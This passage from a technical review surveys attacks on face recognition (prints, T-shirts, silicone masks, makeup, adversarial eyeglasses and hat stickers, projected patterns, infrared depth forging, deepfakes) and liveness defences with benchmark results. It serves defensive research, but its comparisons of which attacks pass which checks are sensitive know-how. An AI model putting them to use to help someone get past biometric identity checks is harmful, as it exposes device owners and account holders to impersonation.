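Earlier experiments had similar results. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews several and finds that matchers without PAD accepted over 90% of prints and screen replays, with few exceptions. The main exception was an older statistical method, which also rejected many genuine users at the same threshold. Ibsen and colleagues suggest that the better a matcher is at recognising real people, the more vulnerable it is to these attacks. A stricter threshold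 is unlikely to help much, because a good print scores about as high as the real person does in poor light.

Matchers can accept a printed face even when it is on a T-shirt, where it is neither flat nor at head height. The Darmstadt group put computer-generated faces on 100 T-shirts and recorded eight people wearing them in 1,608 presentations. Three face detectors found the printed face in over 99% of the pictures. When the wearer's own face was hidden, two matchers accepted about 99% of the attacks. This result assumes the attacker has the reference photograph, for example from a stolen identity document.

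### Masks

Matchers accept masks less consistently. In the older experiments that Ibsen and colleagues review, most matchers accepted more than 78% of three-dimensional masks. A later test used custom silicone masks of eight people against two commercial matchers. The worse of the two accepted 28.2% of the masks at a false match rate of 0.1%, and neither accepted any at 0.01%.

Although a silicone mask costs far more than a print, its embedding probably lies further from the owner's, which leaves room for a threshold that stops the mask and still admits the owner. A print reproduces the owner's own photograph, while a mask maker has to rebuild the shape and colouring of the face, and the wearer's eyes usually show through. A stricter threshold may reject few honest users. On good-quality photographs, a 2021 Darmstadt study found that ArcFace and a commercial matcher still recognised every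 genuine user at a false match rate of 0.01%.

The gap between 78% and 28% is hard to interpret because the experiments used different masks, matchers and thresholds. *OODFace* (2024) tested masks made of paper, sandstone, paper pulp and silicone, and found that their effect on matchers depends on the material. The samples of masks are also tiny. *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture* (Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new dataset of silicone mask attacks that contains 72,000 attack images but only four masks. In a test with so few masks, one unusually good or bad mask could change the result considerably.

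### Makeup for impersonation and for concealment

The 2021 Darmstadt study, *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited* by Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues, tested whether skilled makeup artists could pass as someone else and whether matchers could still recognise the artists under the makeup. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at each false match rate.

| False match rate | Impersonation, ArcFace | Impersonation, commercial | Concealment, ArcFace | Concealment, commercial |
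|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.2% | 88.9% | 41.0% | 70.9% |
| 0.1% | 68.6% | 68.5% | 67.5% | 76.7% |
| 0.01% | 37.3% | 53.7% | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| 0.001% | 9.8% | 20.4% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

The impersonation rate was almost 70% at a false match rate of 0.1%, the setting that the European border agency Frontex recommends. In earlier collections of makeup attacks, the impersonation rate at the same setting was between 8% and 20%.

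Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the images. They searched the internet by hand for artists who seemed highly skilled, used only high-definition videos, and picked out sharp, frontal frames with nothing covering the face. Artists post the transformations that worked, so the sample left out the failures. An attacker at a door also can't choose the best frame from a video. The figure is a fair estimate of what an excellent artist can achieve at their best, but not of how often makeup attacks in general would succeed.

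It also rests on very little data. The percentages correspond to 35 of 51 images for ArcFace and 37 of 54 for the commercial matcher, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points. The true uncertainty is greater, because the set contains only seven pictures of artists without makeup, which suggests that about seven people made all the attacks. Drozdowski and colleagues conclude that skill matters more than initial resemblance to the target, since the artists' bare faces scored no higher against their targets than strangers' faces do. Earlier work found that resemblance helps, and about seven skilled artists are too few to determine which matters more.

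Raising a matcher's similarity threshold makes impersonation harder but concealment easier, because a person's face must then be more similar to their own reference image to match. Concealment is of little use against a phone or an office door, which stays locked without a match. It matters when a system is used to find people who should be stopped, such as those on a watchlist.

Makeup that imitates ageing is a milder form of concealment. Kotwal, Mostaani and Marcel (2020), in *Detection of Age-Induced Makeup Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, recorded more than 200 videos of people in old-age makeup at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland. The makeup lowered a matcher's median score by 14%. In the Darmstadt study, concealment makeup cut ArcFace's average score by more than half, although the two scores use different scales, so the comparison is rough. The number of people the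 matcher would miss also depends on how far above the threshold they normally score. With a 14% fall, someone who normally scores 0.70 would score about 0.60 and still pass a threshold of 0.5.

### Patterns computed from the model

A photograph or a mask works because it looks like the owner. Another kind of attack uses a pattern that means nothing to a human observer but exploits the network's calculations. Someone with a copy of the network can compute how a small change to each pixel would affect its output. They repeat this many times, changing only the area that an accessory covers, to produce a pattern that moves the output towards another person.

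Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), did this with the fronts of eyeglass frames. If $x$ is a photograph of the wearer, $r$ the pattern on the frames, $f$ the network and $t$ the target person, the attacker looks for the pattern that minimises the total loss over a whole set $X$ of photographs:

$$\min_r \sum_{x \in X} L\big(f(x + r),\, t\big)$$

The sum covers many photographs because the wearer will never stand exactly the same way twice. A pattern computed for a single photograph may stop working when the head turns slightly, so the attacker needs one that works on average across all of them.

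Printing also limits which patterns can work. When the researchers could alter every pixel of a digital face, an average change of 1.7 on the usual 256-step colour scale was enough to fool the network. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, which would hide such a small change. Physical patterns therefore have to be bold, and the researchers favoured smooth areas of colour that a printer can reproduce.

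Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in front of two classifiers, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. They stood at a fixed distance in a windowless room with neutral expressions. The classifiers failed to recognise them in 80% to 100% of pictures. At first, one of the three could not fool the smaller classifier in any of his pictures. He was the only one of its 10 people who wore glasses in the training photographs, so the network had probably learned to use glasses to identify him. He fooled it only when he wore larger frames.

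Impersonation was less reliable. Each wearer tried to pass as one target on each classifier. When success also required the classifier to be confident in its answer, two of the six attempts succeeded in every picture, one in 75%, one in 48%, and two in none. The frames had worked every time against both classifiers in edited images. The classifiers' task was also easier to get wrong than that of a phone's matcher, because they had to choose someone from a fixed list, whereas a matcher accepts a face only if its embedding falls close to the owner's.

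In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) attacked an ArcFace matcher with a printed sticker on a hat. They aimed only to conceal the wearer's identity, so they designed the pattern to minimise the cosine similarity between the wearer's new embedding and the stored one. In a test with 10 people, the similarity fell by more than 0.5 in most cases and ended at 0.2 or below for nine of them. They give no success rate because it depends on the operator's threshold, but they cite ArcFace thresholds of between 0.33 and 0.82. Even at 0.33, the most lenient of these, the matcher would have failed to recognise nine of the ten people.

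They then photographed four of the ten people with their heads turned or tilted and in three kinds of light. The sticker still lowered the similarity, but by less when the head tilted back and hid part of the sticker. The sticker was also less effective against other matchers than against the one used to design it.

Both the glasses and the hat required a complete copy of the network, which the owner of a phone or a door is unlikely to provide. Sharif and colleagues also attacked a commercial service without knowing how it worked. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries. But they tested only edited images, and they used the service's confidence scores to guide the search. A locked phone gives only a yes or a no and soon stops accepting attempts.

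Attackers can also design the pattern on a public network in the hope that it will fool the target system. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that a printed patch designed with only the similarity scores from ArcFace also fooled an older matcher, FaceNet, with a high success rate. It did not test commercial matchers, outdoor light or varied camera angles. *FACESEC*, a comparison of attacks on five face recognition systems, found that knowing the network's architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing its training data. A vendor that builds its product on a well-known public architecture may therefore be revealing the more useful information to attackers.

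Computed patterns can also be applied to the skin as makeup. In *Real-World Adversarial Examples Involving Makeup Application*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021) designed full-face makeup with full access to a classifier of eight people. They blurred the design during the calculation to allow for an unsteady hand. The classifier did not recognise the wearer in any of the video frames. The paper's text also gives attack accuracies of 84% and 96%, but a figure caption describes these as the rates at which the classifier correctly recognised the attacker, so they aren't evidence that the attack worked.

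Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, replace the makeup with a projector that casts a computed pattern onto the attacker's face. Skin, daylight and the camera's own processing change the projected colours, so the researchers simulate all three when designing the pattern. They report in the supplement that misalignment between pattern and face was negligible in 50 physical tests. The attacker can switch targets without making a new object, and nothing covers the face. Liu and colleagues argue that this avoids the failed liveness checks common with masks.

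Fitzsimmons and Czajka studied a reflection attack that needs no calculation. A screen and a sheet of glass superimpose the target's face on the attacker's, and the matcher receives a blend of the two. At a false match rate of 1%, the matchers accepted between 0.04% and 13.7% of frames. The highest figure, for ArcFace, is misleading because nearly all those matches were to a third person, which wouldn't unlock the target's phone. The highest match rate against the intended target was 7.3% of frames, for buffalo_l, but at least one frame matched the target in 27 of 100 videos. A check that accepts the best frame of a video is therefore much easier to fool than one that judges a single picture.

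### Cost, skill and visible traces

The table compares the attacks. The experiments used different thresholds and test conditions, so only large differences between their results mean much. The last column is partly inference, since most of these experiments didn't include PAD.

| Attack | Cost and skill | Knowledge of the model | Result without PAD | Traces a PAD could look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
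| Print or screen | Very low | None | Usually over 90% accepted | Flatness, paper texture, screen patterns |
| Printed T-shirt | Low | None | About 99% accepted | A face at chest height |
| Custom silicone mask | High cost, specialist maker | None | 28% accepted at worst in the commercial test | Skin texture, lack of a pulse |
| Impersonation makeup | Exceptional skill | None | 69% of selected images accepted | Heavy makeup on a live face |
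| Eyeglass frames | 22 cents to print, but technical skill | Complete | 0% to 100%, depending on wearer and target | A bold pattern around the eyes |
| Hat sticker | Low cost, but technical skill | Complete | Nine of ten people probably unrecognised | A bold pattern on the forehead |
| Reflected face | Household equipment | None | 0% to 7% of frames matched the target | Doubled features, stray reflections |

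Masks may become cheaper. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues ordered 28 stretchy masks printed with a person's face from a seller on the online marketplace Etsy. They tested the masks against spoof detectors but not identity matchers, so it is unknown how often the masks would pass as their targets.

Kotwal and colleagues built a PAD system that correctly classified 93% of their videos as showing old-age makeup or no makeup. But a gate that treated all makeup as an attack would turn away many users whom its matcher could recognise. Drozdowski and colleagues found that, at a false match rate of 0.1%, matchers failed to recognise only about 1% of people in everyday makeup. Glasses are easier to deal with, because users can take them off when asked. Manasa and colleagues had their genuine participants do this, as in real identity checks.

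Without PAD, an attacker has little reason to try anything more elaborate than a photograph. The other methods are worthwhile only if they get past a detector that stops photographs, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Fitzsimmons and Czajka ran three detectors on their reflected faces, but the "live" faces underneath were pictures on a laptop. The detectors classed 90% to 95% of the frames as live with no reflection added, and 80% to 95% with the reflection at full strength. For two of the three, adding the reflection made the attack easier to detect.

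## Experiments on liveness signals

To reject photographs, a detector has to measure something they lack. Researchers have tried skin texture, head shape, movement on request, reflected light and blood flow. Attackers found better imitations for most of these tests, and researchers responded with more elaborate tests.

### Texture and screen patterns

A print or screen held up to a camera leaves traces in the image, such as ink dots and paper texture from a print, or glare and a pixel grid from a screen. A texture check can look for these traces in a single selfie, so it needs no extra hardware and no effort from the user.

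The most distinctive trace of a screen is *moiré*, the broad bands that appear when two fine grids overlap, in this case the screen's pixels and the camera's. Skin has no such grid. If the screen's grid repeats $f$ times per camera pixel, with $f$ close to 1, the bands repeat $|1-f|$ times per camera pixel. At $f = 0.95$ there is a band every 20 camera pixels, which software can find easily.

Early detectors used measures designed by hand. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Face Flashing*, recount that one of them used a Fourier transform to separate coarse from fine detail, because real faces contain more fine detail than photographs of them. High-resolution prints defeated it. Another common measure, the *local binary pattern*, compares the brightness $g_c$ of each pixel with the brightness $g_i$ of its eight neighbours:

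$$\text{LBP} = \sum_{i=0}^{7} 2^i\,[g_i \ge g_c]$$

The bracket is 1 if the neighbour is at least as bright and 0 if it is darker, so every pixel gets a code from 0 to 255. The detector counts how often each code occurs in the face, and a classifier learns which mixtures of codes are typical of paper and which of skin.

Tang and colleagues consider such methods useless against screens, and fragile because blur and noise disturb them. According to PPC Land's *liveness detection*, a trade-press explainer, liveness checks that require no action from the user still look for moiré, among other signals.

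Neural networks now learn the traces from examples, but ordinary scenes can contain similar ones. Yu and Yu (2026), in *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, trained a model that explains its decisions in words. It rejected a real man because it misclassified the glare on his forehead and glasses as light reflected from a screen. Its average error rose from 3% on familiar data to 29% and 43% on two unfamiliar datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

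### Depth

A print or phone screen is flat, however good the picture. Di Martino, Qiu and Sapiro (2020) argue in *Rethinking Shape From Shading for Spoofing Detection* that checking the shape of the face can make spoofing much harder, but that measuring it often requires complex hardware. Several methods therefore try to estimate depth with an ordinary camera.

The cheapest method is to train a network to predict depth from one picture, using a face-shaped depth map as the correct answer for every live face and a flat map for every print or screen. The network infers depth from shading and texture rather than measuring it, so a spoof that imitates those well can still produce a face-shaped map.

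A second picture with a flash adds real information. In a simple model of a matt surface, the brightness of a point is its reflectance $\rho$ multiplied by the light that falls on it. Ambient light $a$ reaches every point about equally, while the flash adds light $e$ that depends on the angle $\varphi$ between the surface and the beam. Dividing the flash picture by the ordinary one cancels the reflectance:

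$$\frac{\rho\,(a + e\cos\varphi)}{\rho\,a} = 1 + \frac{e}{a}\cos\varphi$$

If the flash is as bright as the room, the ratio is 2 where the face points straight at the flash and 1.5 where the cheek turns 60 degrees away from it. On a flat photograph the ratio is nearly the same everywhere, because the printed shadows are part of $\rho$, which cancels out. *Liveness Detection Using Implicit 3D Features* (Di Martino, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that uses pairs of pictures like these. With several lamps, the system could also identify which one was on, so a gate could light one at random and check that the system identified the same lamp.

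*Aurora Guard* (2019) likewise recovers depth from reflected light with an ordinary camera. On the flat attacks most likely to fool texture checks, it performed about as well as the same kind of classifier using an Intel depth camera. The paper's claim and this comparison cover only flat attacks.

**Structured light.** A depth camera measures shape directly. The most common kind in face authentication, which Apple's Face ID also uses, projects tens of thousands of infrared dots onto the face and photographs them from slightly to one side. A dot that lands on a nearer or farther surface appears in a different place in the picture. If $d_{ref}$ is the distance to a flat reference surface that the factory measured, $L$ the distance between projector and camera, $f$ the focal length and $\Delta x$ the dot's displacement, then the distance to the face at that dot is:

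$$d = \frac{d_{ref}\,L f}{L f - d_{ref}\,\Delta x}$$

A hypothetical camera has a reference distance of 600 mm, 50 mm between its two parts and a focal length of 600 pixels. If a dot on the tip of the nose moves two pixels towards the near side ($\Delta x = -2$), the calculated distance is 577 mm, so the nose is 23 mm in front of the reference surface. A flat photograph at 600 mm does not move any dots.

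Most infrared projectors used for depth checks always cast the same dot pattern. *DepthFake* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) exploited this weakness by adding infrared light to forge the depth reading of a flat photograph. In laboratory tests with photographs of 50 people, on three commercial face authentication systems and one door device, 79.4% of the attacks passed a depth check, and 59.4% passed when the system also checked the colour image for signs of spoofing. The attacker needs a camera of the same model to learn the pattern. Passing the colour check also requires the system's confidence scores, which a locked door would not normally reveal. Wu and colleagues recommend that manufacturers randomise the dots.

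Masks are a more basic problem because they have the shape of a face. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *UiAs*, enrolled people on phones and tablets from four manufacturers and had others try to unlock the devices while wearing high-fidelity masks of the owners. Flat attacks failed on all the devices, but the masks succeeded in 37%, 63%, 73% and 83% of attempts on the four manufacturers' devices. The paper does not name the devices or their sensors, so these figures can't show how well depth cameras in particular resist masks. Each mask cost about $2,000, which deters a teenager trying to pass an age check more than a thief trying to get into a bank account.

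### Prompted movement

A photograph can't blink, and an old recording can't follow an instruction its maker did not foresee, so a gate can prompt the user to turn their head, smile or read out random words. Software checks the response by tracking landmarks on the face. In a blink, for example, the gap between the eyelids shrinks relative to the width of the eye and then recovers.

Simple versions failed early. Tang and colleagues describe one that looked for eye movement, which a person wearing a mask with eyeholes can supply, and another that tracked the lips, which carefully altered photographs could fool. Later systems checked whether the whole head moved as a solid object should. If a phone moves sideways by a distance $t$, a point at distance $d$ shifts in the picture by

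$$\Delta x = \frac{f\,t}{d}$$

When the phone moves sideways, a nose 40 cm from the camera shifts 25% further in the image than ears 50 cm away. Points on a flat photograph all shift equally if they are the same distance from the camera. Some systems also compared this shift with readings from the phone's motion sensors, so a video of a moving head would fail unless its motion happened to match the phone's.

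Xu, Price and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual U*, defeated this approach by simulating a solid head. They built a textured three-dimensional model of the target's head from a few social media photos, animated it to smile or raise an eyebrow, and displayed it on the screen of a virtual reality device. As the device moved, the software redrew the head from the new angle, so near and far points shifted as they would on a real head. The model got past several face authentication products, including ones with motion checks and liveness detectors. Xu and colleagues conclude that colour images and camera motion are not enough, and that a secure system needs another source of verifiable data. Because the model still appeared on a flat screen, a structured-light camera should measure a flat surface.

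Making a face move on request has since become easier. In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked commercial liveness services with deepfakes, synthetic videos of a real person's face, and found most of the services vulnerable, including some with defences against deepfakes. They tested the services through their programming interfaces, so the attacks were closer to camera injection than to holding a screen in front of a lens. Prompted movement is still widely used. PPC Land reports, for instance, that Google's selfie video enrolment relies on guided head movements.

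Tang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the time allowed for a response. The gate has to give people time to react to a prompt, and some need longer than others. A fast computer can produce a fake response within that time. A stricter limit would exclude slow users before it stopped the attacker.

### Random coloured light

*Face Flashing* measures light reflected from the face, which is practically instantaneous, instead of the person's reaction. The user holds the phone about 20 cm from their face while its screen flashes random colours and the front camera records the reflected light. Some flashes fill the screen with one colour, and others add a horizontal band of a second colour, a quarter of the screen high. With eight colours and ten flashes, an attacker has less than a one in a billion chance of guessing the sequence in advance.

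The same recording supports two tests. If $E$ is the light that reaches a point and $R$ is the share that the point reflects, the camera records $I = E \times R$ in each colour channel. Comparing two points $x$ and $y$ under the same light cancels the light, and comparing one point under two different lights cancels the reflectance:

$$\frac{I(x)}{I(y)} = \frac{R(x)}{R(y)} \qquad\qquad \frac{I_1(x)}{I_2(x)} = \frac{E_1(x)}{E_2(x)}$$

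The left-hand ratio depends on the face, including its texture and shape, and the right-hand ratio depends on what the screen displayed.

**The timing test** uses the right-hand ratio. A screen draws each picture row by row, and a camera records line by line. On a screen that refreshes 60 times a second, a picture takes 16.7 milliseconds to draw, so a band that starts halfway down appears 8.3 milliseconds after the picture begins. The system can calculate which strip of its image the camera was recording at that moment. It then estimates the band's position from the colours in that strip and subtracts the true position.

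For a real reflection, these errors have a small average and a small spread. If an attacker films the flashes and displays a matching fake, the fake appears late, and by then some of the strip has recorded the wrong colour. The attacker can try to compensate for the average delay, but their screen is not synchronised with the phone's, so the errors still vary from flash to flash. The system multiplies the average error by the spread and rejects the attempt if the product is too large. The prototype allowed about two milliseconds for a response to arrive. Tang and colleagues tested a simple version of the attack, in which a laptop copied the phone's colours through its webcam. They measured clearly longer delays than with a mirror.

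**The shape test** uses the left-hand ratio. The system divides every point on the face by one reference point, shrinks the result to 20 by 20 pixels and passes it to a small neural network. A screen shows up as an even surface with strong glare, while a face shows a pattern of raised and hollow areas.

To test the prototype, 174 people recorded 2,274 videos. The researchers made the attacks by replaying such videos on four different screens. With the timing test switched off, the shape test detected all 3,000 attack frames (an APCER of zero for screens) and wrongly rejected 75 of 3,000 genuine ones (a BPCER of 2.5% per frame), for an accuracy of 98.8%. Accuracy was 99.8% for people standing still in steady light and 97.3% for people walking outside at night, and it fell to about 60% under the most violent shaking.

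These results probably overstate the network's performance somewhat. The average participant contributed 13 videos, and the researchers chose the test videos at random, so the network had almost certainly trained on most of the people in the test. All the attacks in this part of the experiment used screens. The researchers also say that a silicone mask may get through, since it reflects light as promptly as skin and has the shape of a face. They suggest comparing how strongly the surface reflects different colours, because skin has a characteristic pattern, but they leave this for later work.

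The method also assumes that nobody has tampered with the device or its camera. Tang and colleagues consider this reasonable for a cash machine or a door, but not for a user's own phone unless secure hardware protects it. An age check on a website usually runs on the user's own device.

### The pulse in the skin

*Remote photoplethysmography* (rPPG) uses a camera to detect blood flow beneath the skin, which a mask lacks even if it has the right shape, reflects light at once and turns on request. The amount of blood beneath the skin rises and falls with each heartbeat, and haemoglobin in the blood absorbs some of the light, so the skin changes colour slightly. The changes are too small for people to notice, but a camera can record them.

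The calculation starts by averaging the red, green and blue values over the skin in each video frame, which gives three series of numbers. A widely used method called CHROM divides each series by its own average and combines the results $R$, $G$ and $B$:

$$X = 3R - 2G \qquad Y = 1.5R + G - 1.5B \qquad S = X - \alpha Y$$

Here $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of $X$ divided by that of $Y$. The combination removes changes in brightness but keeps the pulse. If a cloud passes and all three colours brighten by 1%, $X$ and $Y$ both rise by 0.01, and with $\alpha$ near 1 the subtraction cancels them. If a heartbeat instead lowers only the green value, by 0.2%, $X$ rises by 0.004 and $Y$ falls by 0.002, so $S$ changes by 0.006. A filter then keeps only the frequencies from 0.7 to 4 cycles per second, or 42 to 240 beats a minute, and a Fourier transform finds the strongest one.

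A liveness detector only has to decide whether there is a regular pulse, not measure the heart rate as a medical device would. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), an overview of the field, explains that live faces usually give a periodic signal, while prints and masks give mostly noise. One method it describes compares the signals from different parts of the face and can detect a mask within a second. It also warns that head movement, lighting and poor video quality disturb the signal. A replayed video is harder to catch, because a recording of a living person may still contain a weak pulse signal.

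In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) used changing light to give a 3D-printed mask a strong false pulse. Their physical tests on living people, which aimed to make the software report the wrong heart rate, involved only four participants. The demonstration is small, but it removes the main argument for the pulse test, that a mask can't produce the signal.

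Whether a synthetic face has a pulse depends on how it was made. A face swap pastes a new face onto a video of a real person, and earlier work found that the result can inherit that person's pulse. *PulseGuard* (2026) points out that software which animates a single still photograph has no source video to inherit a pulse from. Pulse detectors ought to work best on these "talking faces", and several research groups have reported high accuracy in detecting deepfakes by pulse.

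In *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) checked what such detectors respond to. They extracted colour signals from real and fake videos, trained a small classifier on them and repeated the test with parts of the signal missing. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

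| Signal | Talking faces | Face swaps |
|---|---|---|
| CHROM, from the face | 0.998 | 0.888 |
| CHROM, from the background | 0.998 | 0.720 |
| CHROM, heart-rate frequencies only | 0.943 | 0.547 |
| CHROM, higher frequencies only | 0.992 | 0.798 |
| CHROM, frames in random order | 0.521 | 0.496 |
| RhythmFormer, a dedicated pulse extractor | 0.869 | 0.509 |

The background, which has no pulse, separated real videos from talking faces as well as the face did. A network built to extract a pulse did worse than the crude colour formula, although it would be expected to do better if the heartbeat were what distinguished the videos. Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes also made almost no difference. The classifier took 2.5% of them for real, compared with 2.0% without the pulse.

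Classifiers appear to detect the fake videos by a faint flicker that animating a still image produces. Harraq and Aldwairi animated faces from the first frame of real videos and found that a classifier could tell the results from the originals with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.93. When the software rebuilt each frame from the corresponding original frame, the AUC fell to 0.58. The face-based classifiers also labelled more than 99% of the real videos in a second collection as fake, so they had largely learned to recognise where a video came from.

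These experiments used digital fakes, so they don't show that pulse tests for masks have the same fault. They do provide a simple control for any pulse detector, which is to run it on the wall behind the person. A detector that works equally well there isn't measuring a pulse.

### Combining sensors

Fooling several sensors with one object is harder than fooling one, because the best imitation for one sensor may be a poor imitation for another. The *DepthFake* results give a rough idea of the benefit. Adding a colour check to the depth check reduced the attack success rate from 79.4% to 59.4%, stopping about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have passed.

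Using more kinds of sensor can improve detection. For its WMCA dataset (2019), the Idiap Research Institute recorded live faces and a wide range of flat and three-dimensional attacks in colour, depth, near-infrared and thermal images. A network that combined all four had an average error (the mean of APCER and BPCER) of 0.3%. A sheet of paper lacks the shape and warmth of a face. A worn mask is harder to distinguish from a live face because it has the shape and, as Chen, Lyu and colleagues note, can absorb heat from the wearer.

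Their own system sends out radar waves and sound and analyses the echoes, which depend on the surface's material as well as its shape. In a preliminary test with three participants, either sensor alone could tell a person's skin from a mask with over 93% accuracy if the classifier had trained on that person. On a new person, accuracy fell to 62% for radar and 57% for sound. Simply feeding both into one classifier gave 98% on familiar people but only 58% on new ones, worse than radar alone. The shape of each face affected the echoes far more than the difference between skin and mask did, and the second sensor added more of the same information about shape.

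The researchers then used this overlap. Because the two sensors sit side by side, a face's shape affects both in similar ways, while its material affects them differently. Their system converts the two readings to a common scale and subtracts one from the other, which removes much of the effect of shape and leaves the difference due to material. It was 93.25% accurate on new people, so about one decision in 15 was still wrong, which is a lot for a phone that its owner unlocks dozens of times a day.

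The extra protection requires more hardware. Checks based on texture, movement, coloured light and pulse need only a camera and a screen, while structured light needs an infrared projector and camera, and the other systems add thermal, radar or sound sensors. Ramachandra and colleagues name sensor cost and complexity as the main obstacles to three-dimensional and multispectral systems. An office can buy a better reader for its door, but a website has to work with whatever camera the visitor has.

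### Coverage by type of attack

None of these tests detects a disguised teenager or a stand-in, because both have a live face. Tang and colleagues exclude disguises, cosmetic surgery and help from a victim's twin from the scope of their defence, reasoning that even people would struggle to spot them. PPC Land describes a related case in which a person is forced to complete a check, so the face is live but the check is still part of an attack.

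Yoti's *MyFace Liveness Paper* (2025) lists "disguises and props" as threats, alongside deepfakes and bots. A detector could learn to recognise the distinctive texture of a false beard, much as Idiap's detector learned to recognise old-age makeup. But detecting a particular disguise is a different task from establishing that someone is alive.

The table summarises which attacks each signal can stop. The entries for masks are the least certain, because most of the original experiments included few masks or none.

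| Signal | Prints | Screens | Masks | Disguise attacks | Stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture and moiré | Often | Often | Sometimes | No | No |
| Depth from an ordinary camera | Mostly | Mostly | Unlikely | No | No |
| Depth from structured light | Yes, unless the attacker forges the depth | Yes, unless the attacker forges the depth | Unlikely | No | No |
| Prompted movement | Mostly | Old recordings, but not animated faces | Only stiff ones | No | No |
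| Random coloured light | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker's equipment is extremely fast | Silicone may pass | No | No |
| Pulse | Yes | Often not | Yes, unless the attacker adds a false pulse | No | No |
| Colour, depth, infrared and thermal | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Radar and sound | Not tested | Not tested | Mostly | No | No |

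## Benchmark tests of spoof detectors on unfamiliar attacks

Neural networks trained on example pictures to recognise spoofs work well on new pictures from the same collection, but often work badly on pictures from other collections.

Yu and Yu trained ResNet-50, a standard network, on CelebA-Spoof, a large collection that includes prints, screens and masks. The network's average error was 13% on other CelebA-Spoof pictures. The error was 49%, barely better than guessing, on MSU-MFSD, an older collection recorded with a laptop and an Android phone.

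The network learns whatever separates genuine faces from spoofs in its training pictures. If the researchers photographed most of the prints under one lamp, the network can use the colour of the light as easily as the texture of the paper, a shortcut that fails when the lamp changes. Real traces of a spoof can also be too specific to certain attacks. In *CPG-PAD*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched a network's internal features for patterns that recur in CelebA-Spoof's fakes. They found eye and mouth holes cut in the paper, and fold lines, neither of which appears in a flat, uncut print.

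### The MICO protocol

The standard test of this weakness uses four public datasets: MSU-MFSD (M), Idiap Replay-Attack (I), CASIA-FASD (C) and OULU-NPU (O). Under the *MICO protocol*, researchers train a detector on three of them and test it on the fourth. They repeat this until each dataset has been the test set once, then average the results.

The usual measure is the *half total error rate* (HTER), the mean of the two kinds of mistake:

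$$\text{HTER} = \frac{\text{APCER} + \text{BPCER}}{2}$$

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) here covers all attacks in the test set, whereas the ISO/IEC standard calculates it separately for each type of attack instrument. The half total error rate (HTER) is the average of APCER and the share of genuine presentations rejected. Suppose a test has 300 attacks and 100 genuine presentations. A detector that misses 12 attacks (4%) and rejects 8 genuine presentations (8%) has an HTER of 6%. Another that misses 33 attacks (11%) and rejects one genuine presentation (1%) also has an HTER of 6%, although it misses almost three times as many attacks. A detector that rejects everybody has an HTER of 50%, the same as guessing.

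### From convolutional networks to language guidance

Early learned detectors were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture to find local patterns. One of them, NAS-FAS (2020), concentrates on fine differences between neighbouring pixels. Its average HTER is 16.1% in the *DINOFAS* comparison (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026).

*Domain generalisation* tries to make the features of faces from different datasets alike, so that the classifier cannot rely on the camera or the room. In a common version, a second network tries to guess from the features which dataset a picture came from. The first network learns to detect spoofs while making that guess fail, by minimising

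$$L_{\text{spoof}} - \lambda L_{\text{dataset}}$$

where each $L$ is a loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the second one counts. An early method of this kind, MADDG (2019), had an HTER of 23.1%, worse than NAS-FAS a year later. SSDG (2020) cut the error to 11.3% by drawing only the genuine faces together. Live faces have much in common wherever someone films them, while a print and a tablet screen may have very little. By 2024 the best of these methods, GAC-FAS, had reached 6.5%. Alignment can remove only the differences that exist among the training datasets, though, and a new camera may bring one that none of them contains.

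Language-guided detectors start from CLIP, which places pictures and text in a common space. FLIP (2023) compares each face with sentences such as "a photo of a real face" and "a photo of a fake face", and adjusts CLIP so that genuine pictures lie closer to the first and spoofs to the second. Its HTER is 3.0%, but it was also trained on CelebA-Spoof, which the earlier methods did not use. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues list HTERs for a similar detector, CFPL, of 3.0% with the extra data and 3.6% without it.

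The sentences may contribute little. Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, adapted only the half of CLIP that processes images and used no text. Ordinary training gave an HTER of 4.0%, which fell to 3.7% when the network also had to predict the features of hidden parts of the face. Most of the improvement over older methods therefore seems to come from CLIP's earlier training on a huge variety of pictures.

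### A detector built on DINOv2

Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues compared 15 pretrained networks under the MICO protocol in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026). A version of DINOv2, a large vision model that learned from unlabelled pictures, separated live faces from spoofs best. They conclude that pretraining without labels generally works better. Their results support this less clearly, because Swin, which learned from labelled pictures, came third, and three of the label-free networks did worse than a standard network trained with labels.

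They then built a detector on DINOv2, which works as follows:

1. Software crops the face to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 small patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. Twelve layers of *attention* update each list with information from the other patches, and an extra list collects a summary of the whole picture. Networks of this kind tend to store general information in patches of empty background, which draws attention away from the face. This version has spare lists, called registers, to hold it.
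3. During training, software alters some of the pictures. If it adds blur, the label stays the same. If it adds moiré or the colour distortion of a printer, the label becomes "spoof". The network can then see the same face, camera and room under both labels, which makes the camera and the room less useful as shortcuts.
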